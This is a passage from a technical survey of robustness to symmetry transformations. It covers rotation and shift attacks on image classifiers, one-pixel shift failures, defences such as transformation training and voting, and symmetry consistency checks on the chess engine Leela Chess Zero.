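If the group contains only the transformation that does nothing, g drops out and the definition becomes ordinary robustness in a norm ball. If ε is 0, only the symmetries remain, and δ limits the equivariance error, a standard measure of how closely a model respects a symmetry. The general definition is stricter than either. Any successful norm-bounded attack still counts as a failure, since the attacker can leave the perturbed input untransformed.

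The symmetries in the formula are those of the task, and the model need not share them. The formula uses the original distance d, so a tester can generate allowed inputs without computing the action-induced distance. This helps with graphs, because even deciding whether the edit distance between two graphs is below a given value is NP-hard.

Finding the worst g can still be hard. Tahmasebi and Weber note that a random search for the single best rewriting of a prompt may need about as many queries as there are rewritings, and a graph with 20 nodes has about 2 × 10^18 numberings. The same reasoning applies to a random search for the single worst one. (A model with the same symmetries as its task makes this search unnecessary.)

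Robustness in this sense, like ordinary robustness, doesn't imply correctness. A model that outputs 0 for every pair of numbers meets the definition everywhere, with any budget, but is wrong about both (3, 0) and (0, 3).

### Knowing the symmetries: the 6 and the 9

All of this assumes that the tester knows which transformations are symmetries of the task, and the definition gives bad results if the tester is wrong. Suppose someone treats a 180-degree rotation as a symmetry of handwritten digits. The rotation turns a well-formed 6 into a 9, so the action-induced distance between the two is then close to zero. A classifier that labels both correctly fails the definition, while one that labels both as 6 can pass. Schuchardt and colleagues note that a distance that ignores rotation may suit outlining cell nuclei but would fail to distinguish 6 from 9.

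Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance*, show that invariance to a transformation can be correct for some inputs and incorrect for others. If a digit classifier is invariant to 180-degree rotation, the invariance is correct for a 0, which is still a 0 when rotated, and incorrect for a 6, which becomes a 9. They call it extrinsic for a 4, because a rotated 4 does not look like anything in the data, so the invariance cannot be checked against the data.

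They also calculated how much error an incorrect symmetry causes. An invariant model has to give one label to a whole orbit. At best, it chooses the most common label in the orbit and misclassifies every input with a different label. Suppose that a tenth of all digits are sixes and a tenth are nines, and that each rotated six is exactly as common as the nine it turns into. Any model that is invariant to the rotation then misclassifies at least 10% of all digits, which is a severe case of excessive invariance.

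The assumption is much safer in some fields than in others. The numbering of a graph's nodes and the order of a point cloud's rows are artefacts of storage, and physics determines how forces rotate with a molecule. Schuchardt and colleagues mainly have these fields in mind, and equivariant models are already standard there. For photographs, someone has to judge which transformations preserve the label, and the judgement may differ from class to class. Schuchardt and colleagues' framework leaves out some symmetries that physicists use, such as local gauge symmetries, in which the transformation may vary from place to place. If a task has a certain symmetry, a norm-ball test is not enough to establish robustness, but the symmetry has to be justified separately.

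### Transformations that change distances

In the main text, Schuchardt and colleagues assume that a symmetry preserves distances, so that d(g·x, g·x') = d(x, x'), which they say covers most cases of practical interest. Whether this holds depends on both the symmetry and the norm. Reordering preserves the l2, l-infinity and l0 norms, but rotation in space preserves only the l2 norm. For example, rotating the point (1, 0) by 45 degrees gives about (0.71, 0.71), which reduces its l-infinity distance from the origin from 1 to about 0.71. The assumption therefore fails for a tester who limits the largest change to any coordinate of a point cloud and also counts rotations as symmetries.

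The uniqueness proof doesn't use the assumption, so the action-induced distance remains the only solution without it. But the distance may then depend on which form of the clean input the tester starts from. Cahill and colleagues describe a group that stretches the plane in one direction and shrinks it by the same factor in the other, so that (a, b) becomes (ta, b/t) and the product of the two numbers stays the same. The inputs (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) are therefore two forms of the same object. The distance to the nearest input with a product of 2 is 0.59 from (1, 1) but only 0.10 from (10, 0.1), so a perturbation budget of 0.3 is enough to reach such an input only from (10, 0.1).

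The problem in this example gets worse under a natural repair, which is to transform both inputs and take the smallest distance over all pairs of transformations. The distance between the curves on which the product is 1 and 2 shrinks to zero as they approach the axes, so the budget no longer separates two different objects. If we also allow paths through intermediate orbits, as Cahill and colleagues do, every orbit in the plane is at distance zero from every other.

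Schuchardt and colleagues consider this repair in an appendix and object that the result may be smaller than the action-induced distance, which would violate their third requirement. They offer a different extension, which keeps the original limit d(x, x') ≤ ε but compares h⁻¹·f(h·x) with g⁻¹·f(g·x') for every pair of symmetries h and g. This tests the predictions on all symmetric forms of the clean input instead of only the prediction at x. They regard it as a less faithful generalisation of ordinary robustness, and ask anyone who certifies a model this way to say so explicitly.

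Another appendix deals with cases where alignments can keep improving but none is best. Cahill and colleagues give an example with infinite lists of numbers whose order doesn't matter. If a list's entries shrink towards zero but none equals zero, moving an entry from far enough down the list to the front brings the list as close as one likes to a copy of the original with an extra 0 at the start. No reordering matches that copy exactly, because the original contains no zero.

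The two lists are different but the distance between them is zero, and the two forms of the perturbation set no longer agree. The distance-based form includes inputs whose transformed copies come arbitrarily close to the ball without reaching it, and the other form leaves them out. Schuchardt and colleagues add these limiting inputs to the definition. The problem is unlikely to arise with finite data. *Bi-Lipschitz Quotient embedding for Euclidean Group actions on Data* (2024) shows that for rotations, reflections and shifts of ordinary space, a best alignment always exists if the group is closed, meaning that it contains the limits of its own transformations. The action-induced distance is then a true distance between orbits.

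The last gap between theory and practice is that researchers who test image classifiers often allow only small rotations or shifts, which do not form a group. For example, rotations of up to 30 degrees are not a group because two rotations of 30 degrees make one of 60. Schuchardt and colleagues handle such a limit by searching over only part of the full group, which gives a weaker form of their definition.

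Rotating a stored photograph causes a further problem, because the rotation has no exact inverse. One proposed solution is to define a new distance under which the "ball" around an image consists of exactly its rotated versions. The definition then reduces to ordinary robustness with an unusual ball. This is consistent, but one could describe any set of altered images this way, so group theory no longer gives a reason to think that the label is unchanged.

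## Rotation and shift attacks on image classifiers trained to resist noise

The two-number example proves that a model can pass every test in a norm ball and still classify an equivalent input differently, but it doesn't show that trained networks do this. Adversarial training might, for instance, make a network rely on an object's overall shape, which would also give it some resistance to rotation. Researchers can check this by training a network to resist noise, then counting its errors on rotated and shifted test images.

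Engstrom, Tran and colleagues ran a detailed test of this kind in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2017, presented at ICML in 2019). Their networks are small and old by today's standards, so the numbers below don't describe current models.

### Searching over three numbers

Three numbers describe any combination of a rotation and a shift: the angle θ, the horizontal shift δu and the vertical shift δv. If the centre of the image is the point (0, 0), the pixel at (u, v) moves to

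u' = u·cos θ − v·sin θ + δu

v' = u·sin θ + v·cos θ + δv

Engstrom and colleagues allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees in either direction and shifts of up to roughly 10% of the image size, which is 3 pixels for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 24 pixels for 299-by-299 ImageNet photographs. Software interpolates the pixel values of the transformed image and fills the empty edges with black.

The attacker wants the three numbers that give the network's loss its highest value. Engstrom and colleagues compared three ways to look for them:

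- **Gradient search** starts at a random angle and shift and follows the gradient of the loss, as PGD does. The gradient here has only three components, one for each number. They took 200 steps, each 1% of the allowed range.
- **Worst of k** means drawing k random transformations and keeping the one on which the network does worst. They used k = 10.
- **Grid search** means trying every combination of 31 angles and five shifts in each direction, which makes 5 × 5 × 31 = 775 images. On CIFAR-10 the points are 2 degrees and 1.5 pixels apart.

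The grid includes the untouched image, so grid accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly at all 775 points. Gradient search needs access to the network's weights, while the other two methods need only its outputs.

### Results for ordinary and noise-trained networks

Engstrom and colleagues tested a small convolutional network on MNIST, and residual networks (a common type of deep image classifier) on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, they also tested networks trained against PGD in the l-infinity ball, similar to those of Mądry and colleagues.

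| Network | Clean images | One random transformation | Worst of 10 | Gradient search | Grid search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 99.3% | 94.2% | 73.3% | 79.8% | 26.0% |
| MNIST, noise-trained | 98.7% | 88.0% | 51.2% | 81.2% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 92.6% | 60.9% | 20.1% | 62.7% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10, noise-trained | 80.2% | 58.3% | 19.4% | 33.2% | 6.0% |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 76.0% | 63.4% | 47.8% | 63.1% | 31.4% |

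On MNIST, noise training made the network far more vulnerable to attacks that combine rotations and shifts. A grid search over these transformations could fool the noise-trained network on almost every digit, but the ordinary one on only about three quarters of them. The difference came from shifts. When Engstrom and colleagues allowed only shifts, the ordinary network kept 89.8% accuracy and the noise-trained one 34.1%. The two were about equal under rotations alone, at 71.0% and 72.0%.

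On CIFAR-10 the noise-trained network did slightly better than the ordinary one, 6.0% against 2.8%, although its clean accuracy was lower. Of the images each network classified correctly before the attack, 7.5% stayed correct across the whole grid for the noise-trained network and 3.0% for the ordinary one. For shifts alone the shares were 74% and 71%, and for rotations alone 26% and 27%. Noise training therefore made little difference here. The 6.0% is also close to the 8.7% that Tramèr and Boneh measured when their attacker could choose between noise and similar rotations and shifts.

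Engstrom and colleagues concluded that the two kinds of robustness are "largely orthogonal". That fits the CIFAR-10 results well but seems too mild for shifted MNIST digits, on which the noise-trained network was less than half as accurate as the ordinary one. Tramèr and Boneh's proof that the two kinds of robustness unavoidably conflict in a simple model is one possible explanation. It is hard to say how general the MNIST loss is, because the study tested only one network of each kind per dataset. It did not include a noise-trained network for ImageNet.

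The networks' tolerance of shifts depended heavily on their training images. Ordinary training on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet includes random crops, which move the object around in the frame. Training without the crops lowered grid accuracy on ImageNet from 31.4% to 16.5%, and accuracy under shifts alone from 60.4% to 45.2%.

### Why random tests give false reassurance

Testing the noise-trained network with one random rotation and shift of each MNIST digit would have understated its weakness. That test lowered accuracy from 98.7% to 88.0%, while the grid search lowered it to 1.2%.

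Suppose that 2% of the allowed transformations of an image fool the network. One random draw then finds an error 2% of the time. The chance that k independent draws find at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.02)^k

which is about 18% for ten draws and 87% for a hundred. A search through all the transformations always finds an error. On a grid of 775 points, 2% would be about 15 points.

Let p be the share of transformations that fool the network on a given image. Accuracy in a random test is one minus the average of p over the test set. Accuracy in a worst-case test is the share of images for which p is zero. If p were 2% for every image, accuracy would be 98% in the random test and 0% in the worst-case test.

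The noise-trained MNIST network comes close to this extreme. Its average p is about 12%, and p is above zero for nearly 99% of the images. If p were 12% for every image, accuracy after ten random draws would be 0.88^10, or about 28%. The measured accuracy was 51.2%, so some images must have far more harmful transformations than others. Engstrom and colleagues counted the harmful grid points for each image. Most images had few, but a sizeable minority failed at a fifth of the points or more.

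A random test is still useful because it measures how often the network will be wrong if images arrive tilted by chance. Even without an attacker, one random transformation lowered the ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy by 32 points. Engstrom and colleagues therefore argued that these errors matter outside security, since objects in real photographs are rarely upright and centred.

### Why gradient search fails

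Gradient search works well in the norm ball, but for rotations and shifts it was a weaker attack than ten random guesses on every network in the table. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network was still 62.7% accurate after 200 gradient steps, slightly higher than after a single random transformation.

To see why, Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss of individual images against the angle and the shift. The surface had many separate peaks, most of them low. A search that only climbs will stop at the top of the peak nearest its starting point. The MNIST plots had fewer peaks but large flat areas, where the gradient gives almost no direction to follow. Engstrom and colleagues suspect that the small number of dimensions makes this worse. That seems plausible, because an attacker who can adjust only three numbers will often find no direction in which the loss still rises, which is less common with 3,072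 adjustable pixel values.

The network misclassifies many images in several separate ranges of rotation angles and classifies them correctly at the angles in between, so testing only the largest rotations doesn't show that smaller ones are safe.

Gradient search, a method used for norm balls, can greatly overestimate a network's robustness to symmetry transformations. On the noise-trained MNIST network, it would have given an accuracy of 81.2%, when the worst-case accuracy on the grid was 1.2%.

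The 775-point grid might miss harmful transformations that fall between its points. Yang and colleagues used the same grid two years later and repeated some of their tests with 7,500 points, which lowered accuracy only slightly. The coarser grid thus seems to catch most of the vulnerable images, but it can't rule out errors at untested angles.

### Missing corners and added noise

Missing content does not explain the failures. Rotation cuts off the corners of a picture, so Engstrom and colleagues added a black margin to every image before transforming it, wide enough that nothing was cut off, and trained new networks on the padded images. Grid accuracy was still only 6.6% on CIFAR-10, compared with 2.8% without the margin, and 15.4% on ImageNet, compared with 31.4%.

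Black edges could also explain the low accuracy, since few photographs have them. Engstrom and colleagues tried filling the gaps with a mirror image of the picture, but accuracy stayed low. In these runs, the ordinary CIFAR-10 network had a grid accuracy of 5.4% with mirrored edges and 8.1% with black ones, and the noise-trained network had 12.9% and 7.2%. The filling does matter for networks trained on rotated images. One network trained with black edges had a grid accuracy of 59.9% with black edges and 40.6% with mirrored ones. A network trained on both kinds scored 57.0% and 52.6%.

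The controls show that neither the cropping nor the black edges is the main cause. They do not measure how much the blur from interpolation contributes, since every version of the test includes it.

Engstrom and colleagues also combined the attacks, adding l-infinity noise on top of the rotation and shift. The losses in accuracy roughly added up. If noise alone lowered a network's accuracy by 10 points and rotation alone lowered it by 30, both together would lower it by about 40. Separate scores for noise and rotation therefore overstate how well a network does against someone who uses both, even if each score is a true worst case for its own attack. Schuchardt and colleagues' definition also allows noise to be combined with rotation and shift.

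### How the two attacks compare

The table sets a rotation and shift attack beside a norm-bounded attack on the same CIFAR-10 image.

| | Norm-bounded attack (l-infinity, 8/255) | Rotation and shift attack |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker chooses | 3,072 pixel values | Three numbers |
| Images to search | Up to about 10^3780 | 775 on the grid |
| Best search method | Gradient steps | Grid search or random draws |
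| Access needed | Usually the network's weights | Only the network's answers |
| Typical effort | 20 gradient steps, often with restarts | 10 to 775 queries |
| Distance moved | Within the budget | Usually far outside it |
| Why the label should stay the same | The change is too small to matter | Position and tilt don't matter to the task |
| Appearance | Looks unchanged | Looks tilted or off-centre, but natural |
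| What a failed search proves | Little without a certificate | No error at the points tried |

The figure of 10^3780 comes from letting each of the 3,072 values move up or down by as many as eight steps, so each has 17 possible values. An attacker can try all 775 images, but needs gradients to guide the search through the larger set because it is too big to search completely.

Moving the white square from the earlier example three pixels to the side changes the image by an l2 distance of about 7.7, more than 15 times the CIFAR-10 budget.

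A rotation and shift attack is easier to carry out. In a worst-of-ten attack, the attacker can prepare all ten images in advance and doesn't need to adapt to the network's answers. Engstrom and colleagues point out that this requires little of an attacker without access to the weights, who usually has difficulty finding an adversarial example in few queries. But anyone who compares the two pictures will see that one is tilted. If Gilmer and colleagues are right that few real attackers need an undetectable change, this is a minor drawback.

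Norm-bounded attacks preserve the correct label more reliably than rotations do, at least at the usual budgets. A rotation of thirty degrees probably preserves the label for most photographs of animals and vehicles, but this can't be assumed of rotations in general.

### Earlier measurements

Engstrom and colleagues credit *Manitest* (Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) with first showing that small rotations and shifts can fool neural networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Fawzi and Frossard looked for the smallest transformation of each image that changes the classifier's answer, rather than counting errors under a fixed limit on transformation size.

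Finding the smallest transformation that changes a classifier's label requires a way to compare transformations of different kinds, such as a turn of 5 degrees and a shift of two pixels. The l2 distance between the original and transformed images is unsuitable because it stays the same once an object no longer overlaps its old position, however much further the object moves or turns. Fawzi and Frossard instead add up the small l2 changes as the image is transformed gradually, and use the total along the shortest route as the distance. Their program tries transformations in order of increasing distance from the original image and stops when the label changes.

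The action-induced distance is zero between the original image and each of these transformed images. Fawzi and Frossard instead measure how far an image must move along its orbit before the classifier changes its label.

On CIFAR-10, small transformations were often enough to change the classifier's label. For images with average resistance or less, people could hardly see the transformation. Clean accuracy was also a poor predictor of resistance. Adding a third layer to a network lowered its test error only from 25.0% to 22.7% but greatly increased its resistance to transformations.

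The outward search becomes slow as the number of transformation parameters grows. *Geometric robustness of deep networks* (Kanbak, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2017) replaced it with gradient steps. Each step computes the gradient of the classifier's scores with respect to the pixels, keeps only the part that a rotation, shift or change of scale could produce, and applies the corresponding transformation. On MNIST digits with all three kinds of change, this took 3.1 seconds per image instead of 29.5. The transformations it found were almost as small, with an average size of 1.26 against 1.25 by the paper's measure.

 

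This success with gradient steps conflicts less with the failure of gradient search above than it seems to. Kanbak and colleagues compared their method with the slower search only on MNIST, using a small network, and they sought the nearest error rather than the worst one within a limit. Engstrom and colleagues doubt that the method comes close to the true worst case on harder images, because the loss is so uneven.

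Kanbak and colleagues also measured the resistance of networks trained on ImageNet, which they believed nobody had done before. Within each family of networks, deeper ones were more resistant. Random transformations ranked the networks similarly to worst-case ones, but not identically, so someone relying on a random test could choose a less resistant network.

Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, used a flow attack that can move each pixel by its own small amount. A penalty for moving neighbouring pixels differently keeps the warp smooth. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks trained against PGD, the warps succeeded on 28% to 50% of attempts, while two norm-bounded attacks on the same networks succeeded on 1% to 23%.

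A warp made for one image is not a symmetry of the task, so it isn't guaranteed to preserve the label. Xiao and colleagues relied on how the pictures look, showing 93 people pairs of ImageNet-style pictures for two seconds and asking which was more realistic. People chose the warped picture 47% of the time, close to the 50% expected if they couldn't tell them apart.

### Training and voting against rotation

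The obvious defence is to rotate and shift the training images at random. Engstrom and colleagues found that this raised grid accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 2.8% to 58.9%. On ImageNet it raised grid accuracy only from 31.4% to 32.9%, and accuracy on clean images fell from 76.0% to 66.0%. Accuracy on ImageNet under one random transformation rose by five points, so testing only with random transformations would have overstated the improvement.

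Adversarial training would use the worst transformation of each image, but searching the full grid at every step would make training hundreds of times slower. Engstrom and colleagues instead used a method called worst of ten, whichTries ten random transformations each time an image comes up and updates the weights on the one with the highest loss. This takes about six times as long as ordinary training because it needs ten forward passes and one backward pass instead of one of each.

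Their other defence requires no change to training. The system makes several copies of each incoming image with small random rotations (up to 15 degrees) and shifts (up to 5% of the image size), classifies each copy, and returns the most common label. If only a few transformations fool the network, an attacker may find one of them, but most of the random copies will not fool it.

The table gives grid accuracy without and with voting. Both kinds of rotation training used rotations of up to 40 degrees and shifts of up to about 13% of the image size, a slightly wider range than the attacker used.

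| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26.0% → 18.8% | 2.8% → 7.9% | 31.4% → 40.2% |
| Random transformations | 97.0% → 97.7% | 61.7% → 76.5% | 33.9% → 47.0% |
| Worst of ten | 97.9% → 98.5% | 71.2% → 81.5% | 50.2% → 56.2% |

Worst-of-ten training helped most on ImageNet, where random transformations had barely helped. It also barely reduced accuracy on clean images. With the narrower 30-degree range, the ImageNet network scored 76.1% on clean images, the same as after ordinary training, and 52.8% on the grid.

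Voting helped in most cases but made the ordinary MNIST network worse, probably because the copies start from the attacker's image. If the attacker has already turned a digit by 30 degrees, some copies end up at 45 degrees, where a network never trained on rotated digits does badly. This would explain why, for every dataset and both kinds of rotation training, the networks trained on the wider range gained more from voting than those trained on the attacker's range. Voting also lowered the ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on clean images from 92.6% to 80.4%.

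Yang and colleagues improved on this by adding a penalty during training whenever the network's outputs for an image and its transformed copy differ. On CIFAR-10, the penalty raised grid accuracy from 71.2% to 77.5% with worst-of-ten training, and from 58.3% to 73.5% with a single random transformation per image. Training on a single transformation with the penalty therefore gave higher grid accuracy than worst-of-ten training without it, and took much less computation.

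Their best CIFAR-10 result, 78.9%, came from choosing the training transformations by gradient search. This is surprising because gradient search failed as an attack. Perhaps training needs only a fairly harmful transformation each time, while testing requires finding the worst one.

*Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* (2025) describes a more recent defence that uses the idea of voting to weaken norm-bounded attacks. It applies small shifts to an image at test time. Small rotations also work on an ImageNet network, though less well, and they take more computation because they need interpolation.

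### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Ordinary networks still make these errors. *Alias-Free ViT* tested vision transformers, a newer type of image classifier, on a grid of 169 shifts of up to six pixels in each direction.

*Alias-Free ViT* (2025) reports results for image shifts in which pixels that left the frame on one side came back on the other, so no content was lost. Under the worst shift, a very small transformer lost 25% of its accuracy and a larger one lost 14%. Versions redesigned so that shifting the input barely affects the result lost 2% or less.

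A network made more robust to shifts can still be vulnerable to rotations. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) describes convolutional networks that average each feature over the whole image, so that the feature's position no longer matters. This redesign made the networks more robust to shifts but brought no significant improvement under rotation, where all the networks lost accuracy steadily as the angle grew from 0 to 20 degrees.

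None of these networks had trained against noise. Grid searches on recent noise-trained networks are hard to find, and the closest substitute is the flow attack of Xiao and colleagues. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) gives results for networks that had each trained on one kind of attack:

| Trained against | Clean images | l2 noise | l-infinity noise | Flow attack |
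|---|---|---|---|---|
| l2 noise | 90.0% | 84.0% | 7.6% | 5.3% |
| l-infinity noise | 84.5% | 81.7% | 58.4% | 43.5% |
| Flow attack | 83.3% | 77.6% | 1.5% | 69.8% |

The l2 network's robustness also didn't carry over. It was almost perfectly robust to the noise it was trained on but failed against warps. The l-infinity network's robustness partly carried over, since it kept about half its clean accuracy under an attack it wasn't trained against.

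That result may not extend to rotations, however. *Pareto Adversarial Robustness* (2021) found that flow attacks tend to rearrange pixels within small regions without moving the overall shape. Such a change is closer to noise than a 30-degree turn is, so noise training could plausibly help against flow attacks but not rotations.

Xie, He and Fang (2026) state in *TaFD* that norm-bounded robustness rarely transfers to other kinds of attack. Most of the networks they compared were trained on five attacks at once, including both kinds of noise, the flow attack and a colour change. Even so, the CIFAR-100 network that did best against l-infinity noise classified 24.0% of images correctly under that noise and only 5.4% under the flow attack. A network trained on the average of the losses from all five attacks scored 8.4% under the noise and 20.5% under the flow attack.

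Xie and colleagues propose a network that uses an image's frequency pattern to predict which kind of attack altered it, then passes the image to a specialised component. On CIFAR-10, this scored 33.3% under l-infinity noise, compared with 19.5% for averaging, and 41.1% under the flow attack, compared with 40.6%.

The direct evidence that resistance to noise does not carry over to whole-image rotations and shifts still comes mainly from the small networks of 2017 to 2019. The leading noise-trained networks on RobustBench resist noise far better than those did, and they might resist rotation better too. Testing this would take little compute, since a 775-point grid search over the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 requires fewer than eight million predictions per network.

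## Is the transformed input really the same input?

Rotating a photograph crops and resamples it, so the result is not an exact copy of the original. People also usually take photographs upright, so a network may fail on a tilted one because it has seen few like it. On this view, the rotation results show only that networks do badly on altered and unfamiliar pictures, as we would expect. Engstrom and colleagues ruled out cropping as the main cause with padding controls, but those controls did not rule out resampling or unfamiliarity.

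Shifting an image by exactly one pixel requires no interpolation and doesn't make the image look unusual, so it is a cleaner test than rotation. Chess positions, point clouds and graphs allow even better tests because they have symmetries that lose no information.

### One-pixel shifts

Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, tested six ImageNet networks on 1,000 random photographs. Each network classified every photograph twice, before and after a change of one pixel. They made the change in four ways:

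- They cut a random square out of the photograph and resized it to the 224 by 224 pixels that the network expects. For the second image, they moved the square diagonally by one pixel.
- They shrank the photograph until its shorter side was 100 pixels long, placed it on a black background, and then moved it by one pixel.
- They did the same, but filled the background with colours blended from the picture's edges.
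- They left the shrunken picture where it was on the black background and made it one pixel larger.

People could not see the difference in any of these cases, but the network's label changed up to 30% of the time. The rate varied a good deal, even between versions of the same network. One version of ResNet50, a widely used network, changed its label for 14% of the cropped squares and 29% of the pictures on a black background. For a version from another software library, the rates were 6% and 20%.

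Interpolation does not explain the errors on the pictures with black backgrounds, because both images contain the same shrunken photograph, pixel for pixel, with nothing cut off or resampled between them. Azulay and Weiss also chose shifts at random instead of searching for harmful ones, so a worst-case test would find more errors.

### Why subsampling breaks shift invariance

These failures are surprising because convolutional layers are supposed to handle shifts. A convolutional layer slides a small pattern detector over every position in the image and records the responses in a grid called a feature map. If the image moves by one pixel, so does the feature map. Many networks then average each map over all positions before choosing a label, and the average doesn't depend on where the responses are. A network built only from these parts would be exactly invariant to shifts.

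But nearly all networks also subsample. To save computation, a layer may keep only every second response. Suppose a detector responds only when a part of the object is exactly at its centre. Along one row, its feature map might be (0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0), or (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) after the object moves one pixel to the left. If the layer keeps the first, third, fifth and seventh values, the original becomes (0, 0, 0, 0) and the shifted version becomes (0, 1, 0, 0), so the later layers receive evidence of the part only in the shifted version.

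Repeated subsampling makes this worse. InceptionResNetV2, another of the networks tested, ends up keeping about one position in 60 in each direction, so its architecture guarantees invariance only for shifts that are multiples of 60 pixels both horizontally and vertically, or one shift in 3,600.

The standard remedy in signal processing is to blur before subsampling. Under the sampling theorem, discarding samples loses no information if the remaining ones are at least twice as frequent as the fastest variation in the signal, and blurring removes the fast variation. Blurring the two rows above with weights 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1 gives (0, 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, 0) and (1, 4, 6, 4, 1, 0, 0). Keeping every second value then gives (0, 4, 4, 0) and (1, 6, 1, 0), which both add up to 8.

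Neural networks also contain thresholds. If the next step sets every value of 5 or less to zero, the totals become 0 and 6, and the invariance is lost again. This may be why blurring helped less than expected. When Azulay and Weiss tested ImageNet networks that another researcher had redesigned to blur before subsampling, shifting a small picture on a black background by one pixel still changed the label about 15% of the time.

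### Unfamiliar photographs

Azulay and Weiss found that networks learn shift invariance only for pictures that resemble the training set, even when the training images include many random crops. ImageNet photographs are quite uniform. Nearly all the pictures of Tibetan terriers, for example, show the dog's face in close-up at the centre of the frame.

One study measured how typical a test image was by comparing the network's internal representation of it with those of the ten most similar training images. A one-pixel shift almost never changed the label of a highly typical image. The chance was close to 30% for the least typical images, even though these were ordinary crops like those used in training. A change was also more likely when the picture took up less of the black background, with a chance of about 10% when it nearly filled the frame and about 30% when it was 100 pixels wide.

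Unfamiliarity therefore predicts quite well which images will fail, but it does not by itself explain why shifting an image by one pixel changes its label. A small terrier on a black background is equally unfamiliar in both positions. If the network had never learned to recognise such a picture, it could have given both versions the same wrong label.

Azulay and Weiss also trained a CIFAR-10 network without any subsampling. It was about 80% accurate, much like a comparable network with subsampling, and its answers never changed under shifts. This was true even for shrunken pictures on black, which it had not seen in training. Unfamiliar data thus leads to contradictions only if the network lacks the symmetry in the first place. (Leaving out subsampling takes a lot of computation, and they considered it impractical for larger images.)

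### Shifts that bring in new pixels

Several research teams have since built networks that are provably invariant to wrap-around shifts, in which pixels that leave one side of the image re-enter on the other. These shifts form a group, because repeating one enough times restores the original image. But when a real camera turns slightly, a column of pixels disappears on one side and a new part of the scene appears on the other, and shifting the image back can't recover the lost column.

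Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, tested older and newer networks on realistic shifts. They resized ImageNet photographs to 256 by 256 pixels and moved a 224 by 224 crop within them. They used 1,000 photographs in which the object stays fully visible wherever the crop is. The table shows how often the worst shift within a limit changed the network's answer. They also checked which of 1,300 photographs of the same class was closest to the test image in the network's internal representation.

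| Network | Label changes, 1 pixel | Label changes, up to 9 pixels | Closest photograph changes, 1 pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 13.6% | 30.2% | 53.7% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 10.2% | 24.8% | 40.8% |
| OpenCLIP | 14.6% | 34.8% | 43.0% |
| DINOv2 | 6.6% | 15.8% | 37.6% |
| AFC | 2.7% | 12.3% | 10.2% |

OpenCLIP trained on two billion captioned images, and DINOv2 also trained on a very large collection, so the quantity of data alone had not removed the problem. The last column is a demanding measure, because a tiny change in the description is enough to switch the order of two photographs that are almost equally close to the test image. For most uses the label matters more, and a single random one-pixel shift changed DINOv2's label for only 2.4% of images.

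AFC is a redesigned version of ConvNeXt-T whose predicted label never changes under wrap-around shifts. A realistic one-pixel shift differs from a wrap-around shift only in the pixels along the edge, so AFC's remaining errors must come from these new pixels. For AFC, then, the objection that the shifted image is a different input is correct, although the errors are still errors, since a one-pixel strip at the edge seldom justifies a new label. ConvNeXt-T changed its label almost four times as often. The comparison is inexact because the two networks differ somewhat in accuracy, but it suggests that most of ConvNeXt-T's errors came from the shift rather than the new pixels.

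Shifman and Weiss also proposed a way to make any classifier more consistent without retraining it. A fixed scoring rule rates every smaller square within the image, and the network sees only the square with the highest score. If that square lies inside both the original and the shifted image, the network usually receives exactly the same input twice. The rule doesn't have to find the object. If the highest score is equally likely to be anywhere, the chance that an attacker with shifts of up to Δ pixels succeeds is at most

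1 − ( (n − k + 1 − 2Δ) / (n − k + 1 + 2Δ) )²

where n is the width of the image and k the width of the square. For a 256-pixel image, a 150-pixel square and shifts of one pixel, this is about 7%. Applied to DINOv2, the method reduced label changes under the worst one-pixel shift from 6.6% to 1.3%, and accuracy from 84.1% to 82.7%. The guarantee weakens quickly for larger shifts, which leave fewer squares in common.

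### Chess positions

A chess program stores the board as a list of pieces and squares, so rotating the board loses no information. Orientation matters only because pawns move in one direction and castling requires the king and rook to be on particular squares. In a position without pawns or castling rights, no rotation or reflection changes the outcome under best play.

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) tests Leela Chess Zero, an engine that plays far better than any person, by comparing its evaluations of equivalent positions. This doesn't require the correct evaluation, which nobody knows for most positions. Software engineers call this kind of check metamorphic testing, and *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) applies it to language models that evaluate chess positions.

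Leela combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Its evaluations run from 1 for a certain win to −1 for a certain loss. Fluri and colleagues generated 200,000 random positions in which each side had the same four pieces and no pawns. They applied seven rotations and reflections to each position and recorded the largest difference in evaluation. In a separate test, they gave White's set-up to Black and Black's to White in 400,000 middle-game positions from master-level games. This swap also works with pawns.

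The first two rows of the table show results when Leela searched 400 positions, or nodes, per evaluation. The other two show results with 1,600 nodes per evaluation on 50,000 pawnless positions.

| Share of positions with a difference above | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board symmetries, random positions | 20.2% | 6.1% | 0.6% | 0.09% | 0.02% |
| Swapped sides, master games | 0.4% | 0.07% | 0.01% | <0.01% | 0% |
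| Board symmetries, random positions, 1,600 nodes | 15.0% | 3.8% | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Board symmetries, genetic search, 1,600 nodes | 8.9% | 3.7% | 1.0% | 0.2% | 0.09% |

Small contradictions were common, but a difference above 0.5, enough to turn a draw into a likely win, occurred in only about 180 of the 200,000 random positions. In the published examples, rotating or mirroring a position changed the player's estimated chance of winning by up to 69 percentage points. The engine ran in an almost deterministic mode, so random variation doesn't explain these differences.

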